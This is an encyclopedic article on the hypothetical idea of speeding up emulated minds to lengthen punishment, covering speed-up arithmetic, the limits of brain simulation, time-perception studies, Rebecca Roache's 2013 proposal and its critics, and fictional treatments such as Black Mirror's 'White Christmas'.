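# Speeding up a digital mind to lengthen its punishment or torture

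## How a mind could be made to live through years in an hour

Speeding up a digital mind to lengthen its punishment is a hypothetical practice. It assumes that a computer could run a human mind far faster than a brain does, so that a prisoner would live through decades in hours or days of real time. A torturer could do the same to a victim. Nobody can do this today, and the idea belongs mostly to philosophy and fiction. In a 2013 blog post, *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache described a version for convicted criminals that caused a public stir. She later added a note saying that she did not advocate it.

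Courts measure prison sentences in years, so a technology that changes how many years a mind can live through in a day matters for punishment. How much it matters depends on what punishment is for. Retributivists believe the state should punish offenders because they deserve it, whatever good the punishment does. They usually add that punishment should be proportional, meaning that its severity, or how bad it is for the person punished, should match the seriousness of the crime. Other theories are forward-looking. Deterrence is meant to frighten people off crime, incapacitation to keep the offender away from possible victims, and rehabilitation to change the offender so that he does not reoffend. In restorative justice, the offender is asked to repair the harm with the people who suffered it. A retributivist might want a longer sentence simply because it is a heavier penalty, but on the forward-looking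 theories the extra length is justified only if it does some good.

### Emulations and the speed-up factor

An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, usually thought to be closely enough to reproduce its mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the same outputs as the original, but an emulation produces them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory in its copy of the brain or report that it had none. A court that punished the diary model would therefore be punishing only an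 imitation of the convict's writing. Even with an emulation, the punishment would work only if the emulation were conscious, and philosophers dispute whether even a perfect one would be.

Computers run models of brains in small steps. The program takes the state of every neuron, works out what each will do over the next sliver of brain time (a tenth of a millisecond, say), passes on the spikes, which are the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal to one another, and starts again. Nothing ties the length of that sliver to the time the computer needs to work it out. If the machine takes a tenth of a millisecond over each step, the model keeps pace with a living brain. If it takes a thousandth of that, the model runs a thousand times faster. The ratio is the speed-up factor, k, and the whole idea rests on one rule:

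*subjective time = k × clock time*

Clock time is what an ordinary clock beside the computer shows. An emulation's subjective time is the time a brain at normal speed would need for the same mental life. It measures how much mental life goes by, not how long anything seems to the emulation.

To find how long a sentence keeps the computer busy, divide its length by k.

| k | One second outside lasts, for the emulation | 30 years takes | 1,000 years takes |
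|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | about 110 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 11 days | 1 year |
| 10,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes | about 26 hours | about 37 days |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 16 minutes | about 8 hours 46 minutes |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Roache quotes, wrote that at a million-fold speed-up a millennium of thinking would take "eight and a half hours". A thousand years is 8,766,000 hours, so the exact figure is about 8.77 hours. Fitting one year into one hour requires a speed-up factor, k, of 8,766.

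### Why the prison must speed up too

The rule also creates problems for the jailer. To a prisoner at k = 1,000,000, a camera feed from a real cell would look like a photograph. He could not hear words in a deep voice, because each vibration lasts about a hundredth of a second, which he would experience as two and three-quarter hours. If a warder looked in once an hour, the prisoner would wait 114 years between visits.

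So the prison has to be software as well, with the cell, light, food and any guards or fellow prisoners all running at the same k. The alternative is to give the mind no input at all. This would be more complete solitary confinement than any building could provide, and the mind might not keep working properly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people who want every emulation to have a real or simulated body often cite the damage that sensory and motor deprivation does to brain function. It is unsettled how detailed the body would have to be. On one view, a generic body with working senses would be enough. On another, temperament depends so much on hormones and other body chemistry that a faithful emulation would have to include them, and they would have to run at the same k too.

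If a prisoner's mind and surroundings speed up together, he has nothing slow to compare himself with. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen observes that time seems to pass neither fast nor slow to a mind perceiving the world in its normal way, and that this is arguably as true of fast emulations as of hummingbirds. At k = 1,000,000, an afternoon in a prison running at the same speed as the prisoner would seem like an ordinary afternoon, but he would live through a million of them in one day of outside time.

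### What would limit the speed

In principle, electronics could run a mind much faster than a brain does. Mogensen, following the economist Robin Hanson, says that signals travel millions of times faster on a circuit board than between neurons, and that circuits can change state billions of times faster than neurons react. Ratios like these make a million-fold speed-up plausible, but they compare one wire with one nerve fibre, and one switch with one cell. A brain is mostly connections, and the difficulty lies in passing signals among billions of parts.

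At k = 1,000,000, the computer has a tenth of a billionth of a second to finish each tenth-of-a-millisecond step. Light travels only three centimetres in that time, and an ordinary processor, running at three billion cycles a second, does not complete one cycle. Bostrom's thousand-year working day would therefore need either very different hardware or a coarser model of the brain that works with longer steps.

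On real machines distance becomes a problem much sooner. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from thousands of linked computers called nodes. If the nodes had to exchange data after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, the hops alone would hold k below about 93, however fast the processors were. Signals in a living brain also take time to arrive, so a program can loosen this limit by sending a spike early and letting it travel while the calculation goes on. Feng and colleagues do this, but the connections with the shortest delays still limit k.

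Adding hardware does not always make a simulation faster. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a model of a small patch of cortex on four specialised processors at 22.7 times the speed of living tissue. On eight processors, the model reached at most 15.6 times the speed of living tissue. The neurons' own arithmetic was the smallest part of the work. Most of the time went on looking up connections and moving spikes around, and spikes have further to travel when the model is spread over twice as many chips.

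Estimates of how much calculation a mind requires differ by a factor of a million billion. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat a range from 2008 of between 10^15 and 10^30 elementary operations a second for one human brain at normal speed, depending on how much biological detail matters. The American supercomputer El Capitan manages about 1.5 × 10^18. On the lowest estimate, and ignoring the delays described above, it could run one mind at k = 1,500 and finish a thousand-year sentence in eight months. On the highest, it would take some 21,000 years to simulate a single second of experience. Supercomputers typically cost around $600 million, according to the same survey, so Roache's suggestion that speeding up a mind would be much cheaper for the taxpayer than a thousand years of ordinary prison depends on the low estimates being right or on computing becoming much cheaper. A thousand years of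 mental life takes the same number of operations at any speed, and a higher k requires the computer to complete them in less time.

### How far brain simulation has come

No brain simulation today is both fast and large. The patch of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues ran at 22.7 times real time, a record as of October 2026, has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses (the connections between neurons). It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with wiring based on data from rats and cats, and has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. The same model ran at exactly real time in a 2019 study and at 20 times real time on a custom-built machine in 2023. Researchers in the field hope to reach 100 times real time. If a whole mind could run at the present record speed, it would live through a thirty-year sentence in about sixteen months, or just under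 a day in each hour.

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a CerebroSim run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. They give the computing time, about 2,900 seconds, but not the length of brain activity simulated, so k can't be calculated for this run. A 2024 model that they cite had as many neurons and about half the synapses, and needed 14,012 graphics processors. Other groups use their computing power to model each neuron in much more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a 2025 model of the mouse cortex with only nine million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Future Timeline (2026) relays a projection that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, could hold 20 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, equivalent to the human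 cerebral cortex, but nobody has yet done that run.

The clearest figures for the speed of large models are older, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) collects several. In 2012, a network of 20 million neurons took just under 240 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. A network of 1.86 billion neurons, run on Japan's K computer, took 2,481.66 seconds, which makes k about 0.0004. At that rate, a simulated one-year sentence would take about 2,500 years to run. Hardware has improved greatly since, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe real-time simulation of a mammal's brain as a strain on computing power, memory and the links between processors, even with simplified neurons. They class the human-scale runs as feasibility tests.

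None of these models emulates a person's mind. CerebroSim's neurons are simple threshold devices, and the program connects them at random, using statistics that the team took from brain scans. Its synapses never change. Brains are thought to store memories by changing their synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a model without lasting changes of this kind cannot form new memories. A convict emulated this way could not remember his first year during his second, so he would not experience the sentence as a long one.

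The closest things to emulations are models of very small animals' brains. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons wired according to a map of a real fly's brain, got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, although its neurons are silent at rest and it leaves out most of the brain's chemical signalling. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes detailed spiking models as computationally heavy and poorly suited to the repeated runs needed to fit one to a particular individual. A court would need that fitting if it wanted to punish a specific person. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. A complete map of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, compared with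 about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025.

### Slowing a living person's sense of time

Some of the other proposals need no computer. Roache lists things that make time seem to pass more slowly, including fear, psychoactive drugs, mindfulness meditation and the sight of an emotional face. She suggests that prisons for the worst criminals could use such research to make sentences pass as slowly and monotonously as possible. In an interview that Gizmodo reprinted, she imagined a pill that would make someone feel he was serving a thousand years. She had found no prison that set out to stretch time, though interrogators have used constant or erratic light to stop people from telling what time of day it is. Her list also includes a lowered body temperature, but that may make time seem to pass faster. The usual explanation is that heat speeds up an internal pacemaker,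 so a feverish person counts too many beats to the minute and minutes feel long to him. Cooling him should therefore make them feel short.

An experience can seem longer in judged duration or in felt duration. Judged duration is how long a person believes the experience lasted. Felt duration is how long it feels while it is happening, apart from any belief about its length. Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, before, during and ever after, that it lasts no more than five. Her mistake does not make her any better off. A drug that changed only such beliefs would mislead a prisoner about the length of his sentence, but it is not obvious why that would punish him more.

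*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) reports an experiment on which of the two fear alters. People who have been through accidents often report that time slowed down. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at sixty miles an hour, and who felt that the car took five minutes to stop when it took a few seconds. The researchers reasoned that if time slows for a frightened person as it does in a slow-motion film, that person should see more, just as a hummingbird's separate wingbeats become visible when footage from a fast camera is replayed. To test this, they dropped people off a tower and gave them something to read during the fall.

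Volunteers fell backwards from a tower in a Dallas amusement park, dropping 31 metres in 2.49 seconds before landing in a net. Each wore a wrist display that alternated between a two-digit number and its negative image. Anyone can read the number when the alternation is slow. Above a sharp threshold, the two images fuse and the display looks blank, because the visual system combines whatever arrives within a short window. The experimenters measured each volunteer's threshold on the ground, then made the alternation period 6 milliseconds shorter, which was slightly too fast for that person to read. If fear let people see faster changes, the volunteers should have been able to read the number during the fall.

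Seven of the volunteers also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the falls lasted. After watching someone else jump, they pictured the fall and timed it at 2.17 seconds on average. After their own jump, they timed their memory of it at 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer. If their eyesight had speeded up by the same amount, they should have scored about 79 per cent on the digits. They scored far lower, and no better than a control group who stayed on the ground. Stetson and colleagues conclude that the fall seems longer in recollection because a frightening event leaves a richer memory, which people mistake for a longer duration.

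The estimates came from only seven people, and the increase is barely statistically significant. Part of the 36 per cent increase arises because the volunteers underestimated how long the other person's fall lasted. They overestimated their own fall by 19 per cent compared with the true 2.49 seconds. The result on vision is firmer, but the display tested only sight, so frightened people might still think faster without seeing faster.

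Later studies disagree about how fear affects the sense of time. *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* reviews work in which people tended to judge an interval longer when it ended in an electric shock, though the early experiment could not separate the effect of dreading the shock from the effect of the shock itself. According to *The mind's clock in sport*, novice skydivers who were more frightened remembered a longer jump, while those who were more excited remembered a shorter one. But *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the result stated in its title. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, a study of 37 participants, those whose skin showed more bodily arousal felt time pass more slowly, but their arousal did not predict how long they thought the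 episode had lasted. This last finding matters most for the prison proposal because it suggests that a prisoner might feel the days drag and still judge the length of his sentence accurately.

The effects are also much smaller than the proposal requires. If time could be made to feel 36 per cent longer for decades, a thirty-year sentence would feel like about forty-one years. Making it feel like a thousand would require a factor of about 33. The free-fall estimates were for a fall lasting two and a half seconds, and a prisoner frightened every day for years would probably get used to it.

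### Memories of a sentence nobody served

The remaining method would implant false memories of years instead of making the mind live through them. In a 2024 video, the science communicator Hashem Al-Ghaili presented Cognify, a design concept for a device that would write artificial memories into an offender's brain. The procedure would take minutes, but the offender would seem to remember years. Some of the memories would be of the crime as the victim experienced it. No working device exists, and nobody knows how to write even one detailed, made-to-order memory into a human brain.

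If implanting false memories ever became possible, it might take much less computation than emulation to produce a man who believes he has spent thirty years in prison. An emulation has to compute every moment of the thirty years, including those the prisoner will forget. An implant would need only what a real prisoner remembers at the end, presumably some scenes, a general sense of the routine and a conviction about how long it lasted. If Stetson and colleagues are right that fear lengthens an event only in memory, then frightening a prisoner to make his sentence seem longer also works partly by changing what he remembers, although it requires a real event and an implant would not.

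### Experience, impression or memory

Writing about Roache's ideas in the magazine East, an expert in neurocognition described a thousand years in eight hours as a sentence in perceived time, based on studies of time perception. This confuses two of Roache's proposals. The eight-hour figure came from speeding up an uploaded mind, while the perception studies concern people whose brains run at the usual rate but who misjudge how much time has passed.

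The methods differ in how much time the prisoner has served if a pardon arrives halfway through. An emulation running at k = 1,000,000 and stopped after 4 hours 23 minutes has lived through five hundred years, provided it is conscious. A drugged prisoner released after fifteen years of a thirty-year term has served fifteen years, even if he swears it was five hundred. He may have been more wretched because the days felt so long, which would make his punishment worse but would not add to the years he served. If the implant is interrupted, the prisoner has served no time. He has spent a few minutes in a chair, and any suffering will come later, when he starts to remember.

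## Rebecca Roache's proposal and the argument behind it

Roache wrote *Enhanced punishment* in August 2013, on the day an English court gave life sentences to Magdelena Luczak and Mariusz Krezolek for murdering Luczak's four-year-old son, Daniel Pelka. In his last months the couple had starved and beaten him, held him under water until he lost consciousness, and shut him in a room containing only a mattress. They would serve at least thirty years, which Roache called "almost laughably inadequate". The law would guarantee them food, clean cells, exercise and medical treatment, all of which they had denied Daniel.

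Roache asked whether technology could make the couple's punishment more severe without drastic changes to British law. She did not want to bring back the death penalty. She assumed, without much argument, that retribution was appropriate in this case, since even people who prefer restorative justice would presumably not want the couple to escape punishment.

Readers pointed out two mistakes about that law. Roache had written that the couple would get their freedom back after thirty years, but they would only become eligible for parole. She had also called theirs the most severe punishment available, but a British judge can give a murderer a whole life order, which rules out parole. She conceded this in the comments. Whole life orders were in dispute at the time. As McSmith (2014) reported in *'Life should mean life' for prison sentences despite what Europe decides*, the European Court of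 Human Rights had ruled in 2013 for three British murderers who had appealed against theirs. The prime minister, David Cameron, insisted that courts must keep the power, and there was talk of 100-year sentences as a way round the ruling. A 100-year sentence works as a life term only because prisoners don't live that long, and Roache's first suggestion was to extend their lives.

### Four ways to make a sentence worse

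Roache suggested that if medicine could ever halt ageing, the state could use the treatment on the worst offenders so that life imprisonment lasted several hundred years. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Life Extension Forcing Criminals to Serve Their Time Part I* (2012), a contributor to a Harvard health law blog had already asked whether states should extend the lives of prisoners who would otherwise die before finishing their terms, because they were very old or had been sentenced to hundreds of years. Roache admitted that centuries of imprisonment would cost more, but thought a longer-lived workforce could help pay for them.

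Her second suggestion was to upload a convict's mind and run it fast enough to fit a thousand years of hard labour into a working day. A few more hours would give him several hundred years of treatment and rehabilitation, so the plan was not purely retributive. His therapists, like his guards, would have to run at his speed. Afterwards he could return to a biological body, if that were possible, or go into exile in a simulated world. But Roache seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle the questions about personal identity well enough to make uploading a practical punishment.

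The third suggestion was to make time seem to pass more slowly, and the fourth was to replace prison officers with robots. Roache reasoned that prisons have to keep inmates fairly content because discontented inmates are dangerous to their guards. Robots would remove that reason for restraint. A commenter, David Wallace, replied that plenty of prisons, past and present, have been cruel despite having human staff.

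Roache was looking for ways to make punishment more severe, and extra time was one of them. Another of her ideas, robot guards, would not lengthen a sentence or make it feel longer.

### The argument in four premises

Roache did not set out a formal argument in the post, and she said later that the issue had not been clear in her own mind when she wrote it. The fullest statement is by Roache, in *More cyborg justice*, an interview with a blogger called André that she reposted in April 2014. Together with her replies to commenters, it gives roughly this:

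1. Punishment should be proportional to the crime.
2. The law forbids inhumane punishment, and this caps how severe a punishment can be.
3. Some crimes deserve more than courts can impose under that cap.
4. Technology might make punishment more severe without making it inhumane.

A retributivist who accepts all four has a reason to look into such punishments. It initially seemed to Roache that a pure retributivist would have to endorse them, though she says she is not one herself.

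To support the third premise, she compares the crime directly with the sentence. She suspects that nobody would choose Daniel's fate over thirty years in prison. She thinks a very long sentence may be partly an attempt to turn a short period of intense suffering into a longer period of milder suffering. If that had worked, people should be undecided between the two fates, or split about evenly. Since they would not be, Daniel's killers are losing less than he did.

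Roache's hunch about what people would choose is surely right, but the couple's thirty-year sentence can't show that the cap is too low, because it was not the legal maximum. She could use a whole life order instead, which most people would presumably still prefer to being tortured to death at four. A harder problem for anyone who wants to lengthen sentences is whether any length of decent imprisonment would be as bad as what Daniel went through. If five hundred years would be, a fast emulation could serve them. If no length would be, even a million years would not be proportional, and there is no point in speeding the prisoner up. Roache says that it is not always possible to convert such suffering into years of imprisonment, which leaves open whether more years would help.

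The comparison also treats proportionality as matching suffering with suffering. Many retributivists ask only that worse crimes bring heavier sentences and that nobody gets more than he deserves. By that standard, thirty years for murdering a child might be proportional if lesser crimes get less. Roache rejects "eye for an eye" punishment, but it is hard to see how her test could work without something like it. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford colleague, doubted in a comment on Roache's post that any court could match punishment to crime so precisely, because how bad prison is depends on the prisoner's state of mind and on what happens later. He added that a system in which a man can escape 970 years of a thousand-year sentence by dying already has a very large margin of error.

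The second and fourth premises are consistent only if the harshest sentence courts now impose is milder than the harshest humane one. Roache called this difference the "humanity gap". She used the phrase in reply to Wallace, who had asked why anyone who wanted more suffering needed new technology when the old cruelties were still available. She acknowledged that she had assumed the gap existed and had not argued for it. The closest she came to an example was Nutraloaf, a food that American prisons serve to misbehaving inmates and that is meant to be as boring as possible without being painful. Prisons have faced legal challenges over it.

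Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, feared that the proposals amounted to torture. Roache replied that she would not make a prisoner's life so unpleasant that it was not worth living. But she thought that if people seriously wanted a fitting retributive punishment for crimes like this one, life in prison should not be much better for the offender than death. The range between these limits is narrow, and a very long sentence would make it harder to stay within, since a small misjudgement about how bad each day should be would be repeated for centuries.

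By April 2014 Roache was less sure that anyone could say where the gap ended. She suspected that by "humane" people largely mean "familiar". If so, shock at a new punishment is poor evidence that it is inhumane, and imprisonment may be inhumane even though everybody is used to it. She found it "quite horrifying" that the present system can lock up very young people and never let them out alive. Eight months earlier she had asked how to fit a thousand-year sentence into a day, but now she wondered whether technology could make long sentences unnecessary. She imagined a drug that would give an offender such intense empathy for the victim, and such remorse, that retributivists would accept the experience in place of prison. Offenders might choose between the drug and prison, and victims or their relatives might have a say.

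### The Aeon interview and the press

Most people learned of these ideas through the online magazine Aeon. Its journalist Ross Andersen interviewed Roache, Sandberg and their colleague Hannah Maslen in January 2014, and Aeon published the interview in March. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* quotes Roache on how the idea began. She said that some crimes require a very long punishment, and that many people "get out of that punishment by dying".

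Andersen asked whether any crime, such as Hitler's, could justify imprisoning someone for ever. In the passages reprinted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Roache answered that even one life term for every person killed in the Second World War would add up to a finite sentence. The only crime she could think of that might justify an eternal one was a "supercrime", such as deliberately setting up a physics experiment with a decent chance of creating a black hole that would destroy the planet and all future generations. So a retributivist who takes proportionality seriously has to reject eternal punishment for almost everyone, even if technology makes it cheap.

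Roache spent much of the conversation on subjects other than stretching time, such as ankle bracelets that could keep the wearer out of pubs. She also said that if life extension became a right, withholding it from prisoners would amount to denying them medical treatment. That remark appears in HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year Sentences*, whose writer warned that quotations out of context can sound more declarative than intended.

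Other journalists were less careful. Andersen had written in his introduction that humans could soon be in a position to create "an artificial hell". A Daily Mail report, reprinted as The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka)'s *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years?*, attributed this claim to Oxford scientists and described Roache as the leader of the team. Roache is a philosopher and led no such team. Motherboard treated the ideas as a proposal and, in *Could Altering Punishment with Psychoactive Drugs Fix Overcrowded Prisons*, asked the criminal justice expert David Muhlhausen whether they could relieve overcrowding. He was wary, partly because prison takes violent people off the streets, and a sentence that ended in a day or two would not do that. Some of the public reaction was personal. According to The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think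 about punishment*, someone on Twitter compared Roache to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele, and a blog commenter proposed extending her life on the rack.

A few writers applied the idea to existing prisons. The American Conservative's *Solitary Confinement's Horrors Laid Bare for Eternity* pointed out that a prisoner whose mind ran much faster than everyone else's would be cut off from all company, and that solitary confinement already does this to people without any new technology. Its writer thought Roache's scenarios were uncomfortably close to current policy and took this as an indictment of the policy. Pacific Standard cited the 160,000 people then serving life sentences in the United States, 50,000 of them without the possibility of parole. These responses came closer to Roache's goal, which was to look at "today's punishments through the lens of the future", as she put it in the part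 of the interview that Gizmodo reprinted.

### What Roache believed

Later in March 2014, Roache clarified her position in *The future of punishment*. She endorsed none of the methods, and said that considering them was a philosophical exercise, not a plan for reforming the justice system. They interested her because they raise questions such as whether punishment has to be unpleasant and what makes it inhumane. She also believed that people should assess the ethics of technologies before they arrive, because courts and prisons might otherwise adopt them unthinkingly. She had defended this kind of early assessment in an academic paper six years earlier.

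Some of the changes she had in mind would be unintended. If people have phones implanted under their skin, prisons might have to operate on inmates without their consent to cut them off from the outside world. If people live much longer, perhaps sentences should lengthen too, as fines have risen with wealth. She concentrated on retribution because it raised the hardest questions. Someone who cares only about the results of punishment, she argued, need only gather evidence on which methods work.

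Roache was still trying to decide how far she was a retributivist. She did not think retribution was the only legitimate purpose of punishment, but she was open to the idea that it mattered. One consideration in its favour was that the state respects a criminal if it punishes him simply because he deserves it, since it does not then use him as a means to an end. Another was that people who never saw criminals suffer might turn to vigilantism. This second consideration is forward-looking, since it values retribution for its effects.

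In the April interview, André asked whether anyone truly deserves to suffer. Roache replied by imagining a state that aimed only to prevent crime and ignored what people deserve. It might frame innocent people to deter others, or jail serial parking offenders for years to be sure of reforming them. It might imprison maltreated children for life if they carried a gene variant linked to antisocial behaviour. Roache said that everyone finds this abhorrent, and that the reason has to do with what people deserve.

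In each of these examples the state inflicts more than the person deserves, so they show only that desert should limit punishment. The argument for longer sentences depends on another retributivist claim, that the state ought to inflict as much as the offender deserves, which the examples don't support. Someone could oppose ever jailing an innocent child and still see no reason to sentence Krezolek to a thousand years.

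Sandberg was further from retributivism than Roache. On Practical Ethics, the Oxford blog that had carried her posts, he replied to Luke Davies, who had argued there that the methods would be torture. Sandberg complained that reporters were copying one another and "making poor Rebecca look like a ruthless retributionist". In the paper they were writing, the three toyed with the idea of deliberately making prison worse, but he thought that was hard to justify. He considered rehabilitation and incapacitation much more plausible reasons for punishment, and neither benefits from adding suffering. Davies answered that he had relied mostly on the first post and the interview, which seemed to him to agree with each other.

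### Schulman's charge of advocacy

Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, accused Roache and other writers at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics of presenting advocacy as analysis. He did not think careless reporters were to blame. He wrote that the Oxford writers imagined some terrible use of biotechnology, gave all the arguments for it and almost none against, and claimed to be neutral. He compared them to Herman Kahn, the strategist known for his detached discussions of nuclear war. In his view, the effect and the aim of their approach were to fix attention on one path until people forgot they could take another. Roache had pointed on Twitter to a passage in the Aeon interview where, she said, she rejected extending lives to punish people. Schulman noted that her worry in that passage, drawn from death-row appeals, was that a longer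 life might be too lenient.

Roache answered Schulman in the comments that he was holding her responsible for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, and that she was not one of them. He had also attacked a paper she had co-written on engineering humans to limit climate change. She said the paper argued only that the possibility deserved debate, and that people could debate it and still decide it was a terrible idea. Schulman replied that he objected to slanted discussion by people who were misleading about the slant, not to discussing future technology, and he asked whether she was being naive or cynical. Roache denied doing advocacy and referred him to her clarification.

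Schulman overstated his case when he wrote that the first post did not give even a passing nod to an ethical objection. Roache had said in it that what counts as humane treatment was debatable, and had raised the possibility that uploading a convict would simply kill him. But Schulman was right about the tone. Roache had compared a life sentence to "a walk in the park" and asked how to ensure that such criminals were "sufficiently punished", and most readers would take that as a call for harsher punishment. A reader called James made the same point more gently in a comment on the clarification, and Roache accepted it. She said that the post was much more emotional than anything she usually wrote, and that if she had foreseen so many readers she would have taken more trouble to separate floating an idea from endorsing it.

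She still thought retributivists had a problem, because rules against inhumane punishment make it difficult to give proportionate punishments to people who have treated others inhumanely. Whether this problem is real does not depend on why she raised it, and Schulman did not discuss the problem.

### "Cyborg justice"

The academic version was to be a paper by Roache, Sandberg and Maslen called "Cyborg justice: punishment in the age of transformative technology", with a wider scope than the blog post. Sandberg's part was about implants, and whether a state that may take away a prisoner's freedom may also interfere with his body. Roache asked whether centuries in prison might reform people whom everyone now considers beyond reform, and whether it would be fair to hold someone that long on the slight chance that they would reform.

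The three discussed the project at a work-in-progress meeting at the Uehiro Centre. According to Practical Ethics' *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, they suggested that people might come to see life extension as mandatory, so that refusing it to prisoners would be like refusing them medicine. That report questions this, because criminals arguably forfeit a range of rights, possibly including a right to live longer.

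The paper was still incomplete when an interviewer from The Long and Short visited Roache at Royal Holloway, the London college to which she had moved. "Really it's a book," she said. The Next Web republished the interview as *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment* (2018), and Roache and her two collaborators do not appear to have published the paper since. Her main finding at the time of the interview was that society is not at all sure what it wants from prison. The research had also made her question her earlier view that retributive justice was "old testament". She said "I don't think we can get away from" the idea that people are punished because they deserve it.

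## Time-stretched imprisonment in fiction

When people told Roache that only somebody evil could think up such punishments, she replied that science fiction writers had already done so and that nobody seriously considers them evil. She mentioned a *Star Trek* episode in which prisoners serve a long virtual sentence in minutes or hours, and Vernor Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which criminals can be frozen in time and punished later. Schulman, who disagreed with her about most other things, wrote in The New Atlantis that science fiction had "long since beaten her to the punch".

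The stories use several of the methods on Roache's list and some that she left out, and it isn't always clear which one a story is using. A character who says he has lost twenty years may be a copy that lived through them or a man who only remembers them. Reviewers have reacted to both with similar horror.

### A copy run fast

"White Christmas", a 2014 special of the British television series *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, comes closest to Roache's idea of speeding up an uploaded mind. It aired nine months after Aeon published her interview. The story centers on the "cookie", a digital copy of a living person's mind. The operator can make time pass for the copy as fast as he likes, and does so for three different purposes.

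The first is to train a servant. Greta, a rich woman, pays for a copy of herself to run her house. The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt Trent, whose job is to make such copies obey, gives her a simulated body in a white room with only a control panel, then speeds her up. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, three weeks pass for her in seconds, and when she still refuses, Matt gives her six months. When he comes back, she begs for something to do. Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) gives the first period as two weeks and Matt's wait as about a minute. Six months in a minute would make k, the speed-up factor, about 263,000.

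Greta's copy has committed no crime, and Matt uses solitude only to make her obey. He has to limit how long he leaves her alone. TV Tropes' *White Christmas*, a fan page, says that a copy left alone too long goes permanently mad and is then worthless except to video game companies, which buy such copies as enemies for players to kill.

The police use the second cookie to get a confession from Joe Potter, who killed his ex-girlfriend's father with a snow globe and left her small daughter alone in the house. The girl went out into the snow to look for help and froze to death. Joe won't talk, so the police copy him and put the copy in a simulated cabin with Matt, who is trying to earn his own release. The copy believes he and Matt have worked there for five years, and on Christmas Day he confesses to Matt. Only seventy minutes have passed outside, which gives an average k of about 37,600.

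At that speed, Matt and the copy could not have had a conversation, because one minute of Matt's talk would have lasted twenty-six days for the copy. The police would have had to slow the copy to normal speed whenever Matt spoke to him, then speed him up again so the years could pass in between. TV Tropes calls it ambiguous whether Matt spent the whole five years in the cabin or only dropped in, but if he still had an ordinary brain, he can only have dropped in.

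Once they have the confession, the police no longer need the copy. An officer sets it to run at a thousand years a minute, with Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday", the song that was playing when Joe killed the old man, on a loop. Whenever the copy smashes the radio, another appears and plays the song louder. He can see the girl's body through the window, and he is screaming when the episode ends. There are 525,960 minutes in a year, so k is about 5.3 × 10^8, and one day outside holds 1.44 million years, several times as long as our species has existed. Holder, the officer in charge, means to switch the copy off after Christmas. A commenter under Reactor's review guessed that this meant about 3,300 minutes, or a little over two days, and calculated that the copy would hear the song some 350 billion times.

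Six months of solitude broke Greta's copy, and at the officer's setting six months pass in 0.03 seconds. Unless Joe's copy was much tougher than hers, he would have broken almost immediately and spent nearly all of the million years unable to connect his punishment with any crime. For a retributivist who wants offenders to understand why they are being punished, those years would serve no purpose.

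No court ordered the copy's punishment. The real Joe still faces prosecution, and Doux Reviews (2015) objects that he suffers twice, once in jail and once as the copy, because the police can do it "with the click of a button". The reviewer compares this to online bullying, where people find it easier to be cruel to somebody they don't have to face. Tormenting a prisoner for years ordinarily takes years of effort, but these officers go home for the holiday. Asked whether Joe deserved his punishment, Brooker said that "he did and he didn't", though whether a copy can deserve anything for what the original did is a separate question.

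### Copies for questioning and for work

In Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), people carry a recording of their minds in a device at the base of the skull, and anyone who gets hold of it can run the mind in a simulation. Takeshi Kovacs, a former soldier hired to investigate a death, is held at a clinic whose staff torture him for information. They do this in a virtual room where time passes faster than outside. Interrogators using this method needn't worry about killing a captive, because they can restart him. Kovacs bluffs the staff into stopping and later kills them.

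As in "White Christmas", the purpose is to get information, and speed helps because an interrogator is usually in a hurry. Prisons in Morgan's world instead store a convict's mind switched off for decades or longer, and the world has changed by the time he wakes. He serves the full term by the calendar but experiences none of it, so k is zero. He can still lose his family and his place in the world, which suggests that the severity of a prison sentence does not depend only on experienced time.

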